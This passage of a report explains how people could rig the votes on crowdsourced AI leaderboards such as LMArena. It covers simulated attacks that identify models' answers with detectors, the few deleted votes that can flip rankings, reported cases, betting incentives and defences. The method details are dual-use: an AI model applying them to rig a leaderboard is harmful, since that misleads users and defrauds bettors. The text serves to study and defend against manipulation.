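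Min and colleagues' most prominent example is Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model that rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place over the same number of ordinary votes. They also report that hundreds of false votes are enough to improve a ranking. This is plausible for a model close behind the one ranked above it, but their averages come to about 1,000 votes per place for the first five places.

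These figures are not directly comparable with the false votes in the table of Huang and colleagues' results, because a vote in Min and colleagues' study corresponds to an interaction in the earlier one. In 27,000 interactions, someone who voted only for the target would cast about 420 correct votes, while someone who voted in every battle would cast up to 27,000. Voting in every battle therefore takes fewer prompts but leaves many more false votes on record. Which approach is easier for an attacker depends on whether the operator limits prompts or looks for odd voting patterns.

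Min and colleagues also made the attacker's job harder in several ways:

- When the target never appeared in a new battle, voting in all battles still raised it by five or six places. Voting for the target only gained nothing, and two versions of it lost three places because of the votes they cast in the other battles.
- When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six.
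- When 100,000 votes from other users arrived as well, the gain was still eight to ten places. Spread over 129 models, however, that is only about 1,550 votes for each.

A more realistic test used a trained classifier instead of perfect knowledge. The four targets rose by about five places on average when the attacker had the voting record and by about three with public scores alone. They also rose in a ranking that adjusts for answer length. This test had only 25 models and about 23,000 votes, or roughly 1,800 per model. The formula implies that models with so few votes are easy to move.

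The method achieved much less at the top of the leaderboard. When Min and colleagues tried it on the 22 models from the earlier study, the models rose two places on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth. The results could also be erratic. One version of GPT-4 jumped from 12th to fifth when the attacker relied on public scores, but did not move when the attacker had the full record.

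### Voting against the leaders

Cho and Kim tested a narrower strategy with their InterPol detector. The attacker votes for the target, votes against any of the three models that led the ranking at the start, and abstains otherwise. This requires four detectors, far fewer than recognising every model would require.

They rebuilt a ranking from about 140,000 battles that LMArena released in July 2025, sampled pairs of models uniformly, and recalculated the scores after every 100 new votes. The target was OpenAI's o3, which started fifth. The table gives the number of interactions, with the number of false votes in brackets.

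| Goal for o3 | Voting for o3 only | Also voting against the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 1,000 (37) | 500 (53) |
| 3rd | 13,000 (442) | 1,300 (158) |
| 2nd | 16,800 (564) | 2,000 (243) |
| 1st | 45,800 (1,618) | 22,200 (3,066) |

Voting against the leaders halved the interactions needed for first place but nearly doubled the false votes. The attacker could vote in one battle out of seven, compared with one in 28 when waiting for o3. For second and third place, the strategy reduced both interactions and false votes, probably because the models ahead of o3, apart from the leader, were close together and small losses were enough to drop them below o3.

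Models that started lower in the rankings needed more interactions and more false votes to reach first place. DeepSeek V3, which started 15th, needed 59,600 interactions and 8,137 false votes. Llama 4 Scout, which started 45th, needed 64,700 and 8,871. A better detector helped with these long climbs. With a detector that counted words, Llama 4 Scout needed 85,200 interactions. The two detectors did equally well at moving o3 to first place.

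The reconstructed ranking was small. If o3 appeared in one battle out of 28, there were about 55 models, with roughly 5,000 honest votes each, so Llama 4 Scout's climb took more false votes than a typical model had honest votes. The small size probably explains much of the difference from Huang and colleagues' simulation, in which a fifth-placed model needed 206,000 interactions to reach first place using only votes for the target. Their record had 12 times as many votes and more than twice as many models, so each false vote moved the target less and the target came up less often. The two figures therefore don't show that Arena became four times easier to manipulate between 2024 and 2025.

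### Applying the figures to Arena in late 2026

All three teams worked offline, and for the results above they assumed that the site does nothing to stop the attacker. Limits on how often a user can vote, Arena's cap on repeated prompts and its filter for unusual voters all make a real attack harder. Cho and Kim present their interaction counts as evidence of relative risk, not as estimates of how many interactions an attack on the live site would take.

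A larger pool of models also makes an attack harder. If the site drew evenly from all 427 models on Arena's main text ranking, a given model would appear in one battle out of 214, and someone who voted only for that model would need more than three times as many interactions per vote as with 129 models. The real number is probably lower, because the list still includes LLaMA 13B and other models from 2023, which are unlikely to come up often now. Huang and colleagues point out that a newly released model is more likely to be drawn. An attacker targeting a new model therefore gets more chances to vote, and each vote has a bigger effect, although honest votes also arrive faster.

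A false vote now moves a top-five model roughly twice as far as in the 2024 simulation, even though the ranking rests on 9.2 million votes, 5.5 times as many as in Huang and colleagues' record. The formula depends on the number of votes for the model being moved, and the leading models are usually recent, so they have had less time to collect votes. The top five in the simulation had 36,000 votes each on average. In mid-November 2026, the top five on Arena averaged 20,000, and the leader had 4,273.

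Small score gaps also make an attack easier. In the same mid-November ranking, Gemini 4 Argon, with 20,779 votes, was four points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. By the formula, about 240 false wins would have closed the gap. At one battle in 214, that would take about 51,000 interactions, slightly more than the 45,000 that Huang and colleagues found for a move from second to first. The larger pool roughly cancels out the smaller number of votes needed. Lowering Carbon's score by four points would take only about 50 false losses, or 11,000 interactions, because Carbon had so few votes. These estimates go out of date quickly, since a week later the gap had grown to seven points without any sign of manipulation.

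These estimates are for swapping the order of the two models in the table. Moving Argon's whole confidence interval above Carbon's would take a rise of about 19 points, or 1,200 false wins. The distinction has mattered more since LMArena began ranking models by score alone. It used to show only the best rank that a model's interval allowed, so several models could share a place and a small change in score often made no visible difference. Huang and colleagues and Min and colleagues both ranked models by score, so their simulations are closer to the current display than to the one in use at the time.

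Lower in the table, a few points can move a model many places. The 30th-ranked model in mid-November had a score of 1481 and 13,498 votes. About 230 false wins would have raised its score by six points, level with the models in 20th and 21st place. Its rank spread already ran from 14th to 50th, so a careful reader would learn little from the move, but a company could still advertise the higher rank.

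The formula and the simulation by Min and colleagues count every vote equally, but Arena gives some battles more weight than others. Some false votes would therefore have more effect than calculated and others less, which adds some uncertainty to all of these estimates.

Rankings for particular kinds of prompt are easier to move than the main ranking because they use only part of the votes. On 22 November, Arena's ranking for software and IT services had 3.1 million votes, a third of the total, and its top model led by one point. About 20 false wins would raise a model with 7,000 votes in that category by one point.

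## How few votes decide the top places

The number of false votes needed to overtake a model depends partly on how secure its rank is under the honest votes. Statisticians can measure this without simulating an attacker by looking for the smallest change to the existing voting record, such as deleting a few votes, that would alter the ranking.

### How far one vote pulls the scores

Nobody can test every possible set of deleted votes. According to MIT News' *Study* (2026), there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to leave 57 votes out of 57,000. Influence functions avoid this search by estimating, from the original fit alone, how the result would change if one data point counted slightly more or less.

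In a plain Bradley–Terry fit, each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. One can think of every vote as pulling on the scores, with all the pulls in balance. Deleting a vote removes its pull, and the scores settle at a new balance:

change in scores ≈ −(y − p) × H⁻¹x

In this formula, y is 1 if model A won the battle and 0 if it lost, and p is the fitted probability that A would win. The difference y − p measures how surprising the result was. The list x records who played, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other model. The matrix H is built from all the votes and describes how precisely they determine the scores. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the removed vote's pull on the scores into a change in every model's score.

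The formula is simpler for one model with n votes against opponents of about its own strength, if the opponents' scores stay fixed. Deleting one of its votes then changes its score by about −695 × (y − p)/n Arena points:

- Deleting a loss to an equal opponent adds 347/n points, the same size of effect as adding a false win.
- Deleting a loss to a weak opponent that the model had a 95% chance of beating adds 660/n.
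- Deleting a win over that weak opponent takes away only 35/n.

A strong model's upset losses are therefore among its most influential votes.

To test one model's lead over another, the researcher calculates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them and deletes the votes that contribute most. The researcher then refits the whole ranking without those votes to check that the order changes.

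### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 57,477 public Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. The lead author is Jenny Huang of MIT, not the Huang whose team simulated attacks on the leaderboard. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

Deleting two votes was enough to move GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same OpenAI model. The paper is inconsistent about which of them led at first, but both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, so deleting them could only have helped it.

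Both losses were upsets. In one, a user asked how to package Python code for others to install, and preferred an unfinished answer from the much weaker Vicuna-13B. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred an answer from a small model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B, that listed mostly general AI projects with little connection to C++. When Huang, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters might have misclicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

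The result shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically level. It doesn't show that two bad votes unfairly kept GPT-4-0125-preview out of first place, because the method looked only for votes whose removal would close the gap, and the other version presumably had upset losses too. For a model with about 1,800 votes, the average in this dataset, deleting two upset losses raises its score by less than one Arena point, while the standard error is about eight points.

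Lower places were generally no harder to change. Deleting three votes changed which model was fifth, and deleting one changed which was tenth, while changing the top three took 29 deletions. Every deleted vote in these tests came from a battle involving at least one of the two models that swapped places. Min and colleagues showed that votes on battles between other models can also change a target model's ranking, but votes on the target's own battles seem to have the largest effect.

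These counts are upper limits, because the method can miss a smaller set of votes with the same effect. Several votes may matter a lot together even though none stands out alone, which statisticians call masking.

### Reversing and adding votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing and adding votes. On the same 57,477 votes, deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine changed the top model. The earlier study needed only two deletions, so the extended method did not find the smallest possible set of deletions.

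Adding nine votes was enough to change the leader, even when the higher-rated model had to win every added battle. So a few more honest votes with unsurprising results could also have changed it.

The table compares five datasets. The deletions come from Huang, Shen and colleagues, and the reversals and additions come from Oyarhoseini and colleagues. The second group stopped searching when they had changed 5% of the votes.

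| Dataset | Votes | Deletions | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | none found |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Between evenly matched models, one reversal should therefore have the same effect as two deletions, as it did on MT-Bench.

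The failed searches for additions are harder to believe. Adding a win for the second-placed model over the first changes the scores about as much as deleting one of its losses to the first, so a few dozen additions should have been enough to change the top place on Vision Arena. The most likely explanation is that the search could add each possible result only once, a limit that doesn't apply to an attacker who can vote for the same model repeatedly. With six models, MT-Bench has 15 pairings and 30 possible results, too few to overturn a solid lead.

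The deletion counts also depend on the search method. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 deletions to change the leader on WebDev Arena, ten times as many as the earlier study. On MT-Bench, both studies needed 92.

### Why some rankings are firmer

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is harder to change because its 80 questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones, and because its judges were experts, mostly graduate students. The expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because when a language model did the judging, changing the leader on MT-Bench still required deleting 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%. Using a language model as the judge on Chatbot Arena left that ranking almost as fragile as before.

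The number of votes needed to change the leader depends heavily on the gap between the top models. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed every battle involving the runner-up from the Chatbot Arena data, the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 38. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it rose to 63. The voters and the style of the prompts were the same, but the leader's nearest rival was further behind. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changed the top team in a Bradley–Terry ranking, probably because the best teams were close together too.

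The small percentage of votes needed to change a ranking can look stranger than it is. If a model has n votes at even odds, its standard error is 347/√n points, and deleting one vote moves its score by 347/n. Removing a lead of one standard error therefore takes about √n deletions, which is 45 votes (2.2%) for a model with 2,000 votes and 1,000 votes (0.1%) for a model with a million. Any lead within the margin of error can be removed by deleting a small share of the votes, and that share shrinks as the number of votes grows.

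### Chosen changes and random ones

All of these results depend on selecting votes using the full voting record. Random changes have much less effect. Huang, Shen and colleagues randomly deleted 1% of each dataset in 100 separate trials. The leader never changed on Vision Arena, WebDev Arena or MT-Bench. On Chatbot Arena, where each trial removed about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 trials. It changed in the other 23, which is still a lot, but about what one would expect when two models are nearly level.

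Most of the ranking is also harder to change than its top place. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 votes that would most disturb the overall order, only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Reversing 30 random votes had almost no effect.

The researchers also set a stricter test, which required the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval to end up above the other's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. On the Chatbot Arena data, it took 19 deletions instead of 2, and 12 reversals instead of 1. These Chatbot Arena figures are for 22nd place, not first. For each dataset, the researchers picked the boundary where the two models were closest to meeting the stricter test, so most other places would probably be harder to change.

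An outsider can't make most of these changes, because visitors to Arena can't delete or reverse other people's votes. They can add votes, but only in the battles the site offers, and without knowing for certain which models are in them. Because of these limits, and because honest votes keep arriving, the simulated attacks needed hundreds or thousands of false votes, while nine chosen additions could change the leader in a small, fixed dataset.

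Arena discards more than a tenth of votes through its filters for repeated prompts and questions about identity. When two models have nearly equal scores, a routine change to a filter could unintentionally swap their ranks.

### Careless voters and biased ones

Some poor votes have nothing to do with manipulation. Zhao, Rush and Goyal distinguished three kinds of poor vote in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024): apathetic votes from people who click without caring, adversarial votes meant to promote a model, and arbitrary votes on questions where sincere people disagree.

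The researchers replaced some of the votes in the same Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones and tracked three models. With 1% random votes, one model fell two places and the other two did not move. With 10%, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st. When the 10% were instead votes for the model being tested, Llama 2 7B rose four places, Mistral 7B seven, and Llama 2 13B nine or eleven (the paper gives both figures).

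Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of voters choose at random, a model that would have won 64% of its battles against a rival wins 62.6%, which shrinks the measured gap between them from 100 points to about 90. The order of the models stays the same on average. The ranks in the experiment moved because the random votes happened to help some models and hurt others, an effect that more votes would even out. The operator would need nearly a quarter more votes to separate two close models as clearly as it could without the random votes.

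One-sided votes do not cancel out. A model that would otherwise win half its battles wins 55% if a tenth of the votes always go to it, which raises its rating by 35 points. Collecting more votes with the same bias does not reduce this error.

Nobody knows how many of Arena's votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues assumed 10% and say they cannot estimate the real share. Careless votes are hard to measure because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, with clear instructions and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the students scored between −12 and 27, depending on the models and the quality they were judging. The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena battles agreed far more often, but their agreement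 rate was not corrected for chance, and many ordinary prompts have clearer answers.

An operator that discarded every vote against the majority would therefore lose many honest votes. Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are useful because two models that answer many questions equally well should have close scores.

### When a lead is a tie

Leaderboard places depend on estimated scores, so first place may be weak evidence that a model is better than the one in second. In the week to 6 September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first on Arena with 1507 ± 5, from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4, from 72,099. If the two errors are independent, the difference is 2 ± 6.4 points, and the chance that Fable 5's true score was higher is about 73%. By the formula for deletions, removing about 160 of Fable 5's wins over close rivals would have erased its lead.

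Even a real two-point lead would mean voters preferred the leader only 50.3% of the time. Confirming it would take about 230,000 votes for each model, more than three times as many as Opus 4.6 had.

A reasonable rule is to report two models as tied when the confidence interval for the difference between their scores contains zero. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this rule and calls the order of such models unresolved. The rule can distinguish some models whose separate intervals overlap. In mid-November, the intervals of Gemini 4 Carbon (1526 ± 10) and Muse Wonder (1511 ± 6) overlapped by a point, but the difference was 15 ± 11.7, so Carbon was probably ahead. This calculation applies to a pair chosen in advance, and comparing hundreds of models at once requires wider intervals.

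Arena's main table gives separate ranks to models whose scores differ by less than the company has attributed to noise. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that one model, entered twice, had scored 1069 and 1054, Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was within the expected statistical noise. In the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家 reported two models in seventh and eighth place with the same rounded score of 1503. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

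News outlets can report a model as first even when its lead is within the margin of error. Carbon first appeared four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. IT之家 announced in its headline that Carbon had taken the top spot, but the article described the two models as tied for first.

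## Reported cases of vote manipulation and who gains from it

Simulations show that false votes could change which models rank at the top of a leaderboard, but few people have publicly reported this happening. The best-known account comes from someone who says they did it to win bets.

### A bettor's account on Reddit

A Reddit user wrote that they had moved models in LMArena's ranking and profited from bets on it. People place these bets on prediction markets by trading contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. One commenter put the profit at $10,000, and another at $15,000 from two markets. LMArena answered that a Python script would not get past its defences, which suggests that the voting was automated.

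Nobody else confirmed that the votes had worked. According to the replies, LMArena pointed to its protections, including CAPTCHAs, and said that an attacker might not notice when the site filtered out their votes. It also promised to release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. The post was removed at LMArena's request. One commenter noticed that LMArena never said it had caught and blocked these votes, although the post had given enough detail to look for them.

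The money alone is weak evidence that the votes changed the ranking, because a bettor whose votes the site had silently discarded could still have won if the ranking moved for other reasons. People also make similar sums by ordinary betting. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, mentions a trader who made $10,000. The post may well describe a real attempt, but it is unknown whether the attempt changed any model's rank. LMArena could have settled the question by recalculating the scores without the suspect accounts.

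The Reddit user also argued that others must be doing the same, and named Google as a likely example. An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, replied that Google does not do this and that doing so would defeat the site's purpose.

When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared in January 2025, the Arena team said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the votes. Since September 2025, Arena has dropped votes from users with anomalous voting patterns. This doesn't confirm that anyone has attacked the site, because such patterns can come from careless users as well as from people promoting a model.

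### Five hundred votes against Kokoro

In the other reported case, the maintainer of a speech arena, where visitors vote between synthetic voices, said that someone had voted about 500 times against a model called Kokoro on 29 December. The votes were on a few pairs of stored recordings. The maintainer saw no rise in the site's popularity that could explain them, concluded that they were not genuine, and considered deleting all of that day's votes.

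Stored recordings make it much easier for a voter to identify a model. Someone who has heard a clip and then seen which model made it can recognise it the next time, without the detectors that researchers built for text. On a small site, 500 votes can be a lot. If a model had won half of 1,000 honest votes, 500 false votes against it would lower its score by 120 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. A rule like TTS Arena's, which counts only the first vote on a prompt, would probably have removed most of the effect.

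The maintainer's evidence is stronger than the Reddit user's, because it comes from the voting record and the maintainer had nothing to gain from the story. But it doesn't show who cast the votes or why. The maintainer joked that somebody really didn't like Kokoro. A rival developer, a fan of another model or a bored visitor would have left the same record.

Comparable reports about speech, image, video and coding arenas are hard to find, apart from an audit of an Arabic speech arena, which the next section covers.

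### Developers and fans

AI companies have the most obvious reason to cheat. Goedecke, a software engineer who has worked on preventing abuse, argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop* that they also have an easy way to do it, because a company could identify its own model's answers by checking them against its logs, and Arena could not see the check. He would be surprised if no lab had thought of this, but accuses none of them. He treats Meta's decision to enter a version of Llama 4 tuned for chat as weak evidence that it did not cheat this way, since the tuning would have made less sense if Meta could simply have voted for its own model.

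A company that manipulated votes would also risk an employee or contractor revealing the scheme, and the harm from the scandal could easily outweigh the benefit of gaining a few places on the leaderboard. Testing many variants and publishing the best carries much less risk, because Arena's rules have allowed it.

Fans have less at stake. A person who wants a favourite model to win can vote for it whenever they think they recognise it, and may not consider this cheating. On Arena, honest voters would far outnumber a few such fans, but a small arena has too few honest voters to offset them.

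Bettors don't need any connection to an AI company to gain from vote manipulation. They can profit from whichever model they have bet on, and can bet on a different one next month.

### What the bets pay on

The main venues for betting on AI models are Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency. Kalshi began offering contracts on AI models in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025), and by late August 2025 its contracts on the best AI of that year had drawn $8.1 million in trades. A contract's price is roughly the market's estimate of the outcome's probability, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance.

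DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the trading volume of monthly bets on the top AI model. The volumes from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Polymarket's monthly total peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. Volume overstates how much a manipulator could win because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it. Kalshi's figure also counts every contract at its $1 face value, even one that sold for two cents.

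The contracts all depend on Arena's text ranking, but their rules differ:

| Contract | Pays if first place goes to | Time of check (US Eastern) | If models tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, December 2026 | One named model | 31 December, 10 a.m. | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Polymarket, December 2026 | Any eligible model from one company | 31 December, noon | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |
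| Polymarket, August 2025 | Any model from one company | 31 August, noon | Alphabetical order of companies |
| Robinhood, end of 2025 | One brand, such as Gemini | 31 December | Every contract pays nothing |

The two 2026 rules come from DeFi Rate, and the older ones from Polymarket Explorer's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* and Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*. All four use the ranking with style control removed, which isn't Arena's default view. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) reminds traders to switch style control off before checking the result. A few contracts, such as the one in Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24*, use the scores with style control on.

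Kalshi's tie-break rule can settle the contract on a score difference that may be pure noise. *TOPMODEL*, the contract's official terms, ranks models by "Rank (UB)", the best rank that a model's confidence interval allows, and breaks ties by score. In the mid-November table, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder could all have been first. They would have tied under Kalshi's rule, and the model with the highest score would have won, even by a fraction of a point.

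Under Robinhood's older rule, bets on any of the three would have paid nothing. A trader betting against the leader could therefore have won if a rival's interval reached the leader's, even if no model overtook it. Polymarket's 2025 rule broke ties alphabetically by company name, so Google would win a tie with xAI. False votes for Google would only have had to bring it level with xAI.

Traders can also bet on third place, as Accrue's *Will Company E have the third-best AI model* describes. Kalshi has offered a contract that pays if a company has the top model on any day before a set date, which would let a manipulator choose the most convenient day. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* describes a contract that pays if any model reaches a given score during 2026, and that had drawn $89,000 in trades. Arena could decide this bet without any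 new votes by changing the arbitrary constant in its scores.

### Why a one-place change can be worth paying for

A bet turns a small change in score into all or nothing. Suppose a trader buys N contracts at a price p, which is also the fair probability, and false votes raise that probability to q. The expected profit is

N × (q − p) − cost of the operation

Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* gives the example of odds rising from 20% to 70%. In that case, 10,000 contracts would cost $2,000 and pay $7,000 on average, a gain of $5,000 before the attacker pays for accounts and software. Castle sells bot protection, so it has an interest in the threat, but the arithmetic is sound.

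The fixed time of the check also helps the attacker. Somebody who wants lasting publicity has to keep voting to hold a gain, but a bettor can stop once the check has taken place. The bettor can also wait until shortly before the check and give up if the gap is too wide. But late votes have to reach the site before Arena's last recalculation, and a sudden burst is more conspicuous than a slow build-up.

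If Arena finds the false votes afterwards, the correction may come too late, because Kalshi ignores revisions made after the contract expires and settles by the following day unless it opens a review. Castle describes this happening with a music chart in June 2026. The song "Earrings" rose to first place on Spotify's daily US chart, and Kalshi paid out on the bet that its singer would have a number one, which traders had given about a 2.5% chance. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. No public evidence links the streams to the singer or to anyone who held the bet.

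There is better evidence from cryptocurrency that traders interfere with what they are betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that holders of Polymarket's very short-term Bitcoin price contracts traded Bitcoin itself near settlement to push the price their way. Polymarket announced on 30 July 2026 that it would settle these contracts on an average price over time, and the manipulation fell sharply. The AI contracts still settle on a single reading of the leaderboard. Changing Arena's rankings takes more work than placing a trade, but traders have the same incentive to do it.

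### When the bet isn't worth rigging

In many months, the leader is too far ahead for vote manipulation to be practical. On 24 November 2026, Google's contract on Polymarket stood at 97.25% and Anthropic's at 1.45%. Google had the top three models, with scores of 1539, 1528 and 1523. Swapping the top two would have changed the result on Kalshi, where each contract names a model, but not on Polymarket, where Google would still have won. An Anthropic model would have had to overtake all three, starting at least 16 points behind the leader. If that model had 16,000 honest votes, it would have needed about 770 false wins. If Arena drew evenly from all its models, an attacker who voted only for that model would have needed roughly 165,000 prompts to produce those wins.

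The smaller markets offer manipulators too little money. Polymarket Explorer shows $8,000 in trades among 105 people for *Best AI model on June 20*, and only $274 for a contract on a single model in May 2026. Anyone who tried to buy thousands of contracts there would push up the price or find no sellers. By contrast, the contract on Anthropic for the end of May had drawn $917,000. The risk of manipulation is therefore greatest in a busy month with a close race.

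Exchanges also have some rules against abuse. Kalshi sets a position accountability level of $25,000 per contract for each member. US futures exchanges generally use such levels to trigger scrutiny rather than as hard limits. Robinhood bars trading by people who work for Arena and by anyone who holds important non-public information. Someone who has been casting false votes arguably holds such information, but an exchange would have trouble catching them because it would probably need Arena's voting records as well as its own trading records.

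### What so few cases can show

The small number of confirmed cases is some evidence against large, clumsy attacks. Arena has timestamps and account records, so it would probably notice a sudden jump in votes. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, received about 450 votes a day in its first five weeks on the text ranking. An attack like the one on Kokoro would have more than doubled its daily votes for a day.

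It is much weaker evidence against small or slow attacks. The same 500 votes spread over those five weeks would have added only about 14 votes a day, or 3%, but would still have raised the model's score by about 11 points, enough to lift it from fourth to third in the mid-November table. Without voter identities, outsiders could not have distinguished this from ordinary popularity.

The public record also depends on what operators choose to disclose. The Kokoro votes are known only because a maintainer looked through the data and posted about them. Goedecke points out that Arena has little reason to report cheating by an AI company, since it relies on those companies for early access to their models. Arena also has a business reason to keep its ranking credible. It might therefore have caught attackers and removed their votes without saying so, and the record would look the same if it had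 caught nobody.

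## Detecting false votes and raising their cost

An operator can't prevent all false votes on a site that anyone can use, but it can make them harder to cast, and look for suspicious votes and leave them out of the ranking. Both defences put some burden on honest voters.

### What an attack costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the attacker's costs:

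cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

The attack takes N actions, each a prompt or a vote. The site allows m actions per account, so the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up, at c_account each. Each action costs c_action, and building a program that recognises the target model's answers has a one-off cost of c_detector.

On a site without defences, an attacker needs only one account and can act practically for free, so the detector is the only expense. Huang and colleagues put the cost of theirs at $440 or less. To train it, they collected answers to 200 prompts from ten commercial and 20 open-weight models, paying about $2.20 per prompt for all 30 models.

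Counting each prompt only once raises the attacker's cost the most. An attacker whose detectors work on one prompt each then needs a new prompt and a new detector for every action, which raises the cost per action (c_action) from almost nothing to $2.20. In the simulation, moving a model from second place to first took 45,000 interactions. At that rate they would cost $99,000, far more than the $5,000 expected profit in Castle's example of a rigged bet.

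This figure doesn't apply to an attacker whose detector works on any prompt, as InterPol does. Min and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind in a few hours and tested it on answers they collected from Chatbot Arena. On prompts not in its training data, it correctly identified the model behind 161 of 180 answers, though these came from only three models. New prompts cost such an attacker almost nothing, so the detector is again a one-off expense. A developer that can check answers against its own logs doesn't need a detector.

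Honest users often submit the same prompts, so a strict rule against repeated prompts would discard many of their votes. Arena's milder rule, which limits votes on the most frequent prompts, already removes around 10%.

### Login, limits and CAPTCHAs

Mandatory login raises c_account, because the attacker has to create or buy an email address, phone number or social media profile for each account. Most honest users already have one. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous. Someone who would ask an anonymous website about an embarrassing symptom might not ask it while logged in, which would change the mix of questions behind the ranking. In May 2025, LMArena planned to introduce only optional login, which does little against false accounts unless votes from logged-out visitors count for less.

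Rate limits reduce the number of interactions each account can contribute, so the attacker needs more accounts. With a lifetime limit of 50 interactions per account, an attack of 45,000 interactions would require 900 accounts, or $900 if each cost a dollar. A limit of 50 a day is much weaker, since 30 accounts could complete the same attack in a month.

A daily limit on prompts would also hinder this attack more than the same limit on votes. The 45,000 interactions in the simulation produced only 696 false votes. If each account could cast 20 votes a day, 35 accounts could cast them all in one day. If each account could submit only 20 prompts a day, the same attack would take 2,250 accounts for a day, or 75 for a month. The daily limit LMArena described in 2025 was on votes per IP address.

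Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest people use the site, for example by setting it at the median. A median limit would block many honest votes, because nearly half of users would run into it, and they are the ones who vote most. The dataset behind the simulation averages 3.5 votes per user, so the median is probably very low.

Requiring a CAPTCHA for every prompt and vote raises c_action only slightly. Commercial services solve CAPTCHAs for a fee, and even at one cent each, 45,000 of them would cost only $450. CAPTCHAs also take up honest visitors' time. If each of Arena's 60 million monthly conversations began with a five-second puzzle, visitors would spend more than 80,000 hours a month solving them. LMArena used reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that scores visitors in the background without showing them puzzles.

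### Comparing a user's votes with the normal pattern

An operator can also look for attackers in the voting record. Huang and colleagues propose a test that measures how unusual a user's votes are:

1. Use past votes to estimate how often honest users prefer each model to each of the others.
2. For each of the user's votes, find the probability p that an honest user would have voted the same way.
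3. Add up −2 ln p over all the votes. The total, T, is large if the user often voted in ways that honest users rarely do.
4. Simulate many honest users casting the same number of votes, and calculate T for each of them.
5. Flag the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as large.

Suppose a user votes in ten battles, and in each one 75% of honest voters would choose the stronger model. A vote for the stronger model adds 0.58 to T, and a vote for the weaker one adds 2.77. A user who picks the weaker model seven times has a T of 21.1, compared with an average of about 11 for honest users. The test flags this user because only 0.35% of honest users would pick the weaker model at least that often. A user who picks it six times would pass, because about 2% of honest users would pick it six times or more.

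The test needs several votes from each account. An account with only three votes in such battles cannot fail, because an honest user has a 1.6% chance of picking the weaker model all three times. Someone with many accounts can therefore avoid the test by casting only a few votes from each.

T also doesn't measure repetition. If two models are level, a vote for either one adds 1.39, so someone who always votes for one of the top models against its close rivals looks much like an honest voter. The test detects attackers mostly by how they vote when the target is absent. Huang and colleagues found that it could identify attackers who voted at random in those battles, since random votes often favour the weaker model, but attackers who consulted the public ranking easily avoided detection. The target is missing from almost every battle, so most of these attackers' votes agree with honest opinion.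 In the simulation, casting the extra votes hardly slowed the attack.

### Publishing slightly wrong scores

To catch attackers whose votes copy the public ranking, Huang and colleagues suggest that the operator add random noise to every published score and keep the true scores private. Honest voters judge the answers, so their votes follow the true scores, while the attackers' votes reproduce the errors in the published ranking.

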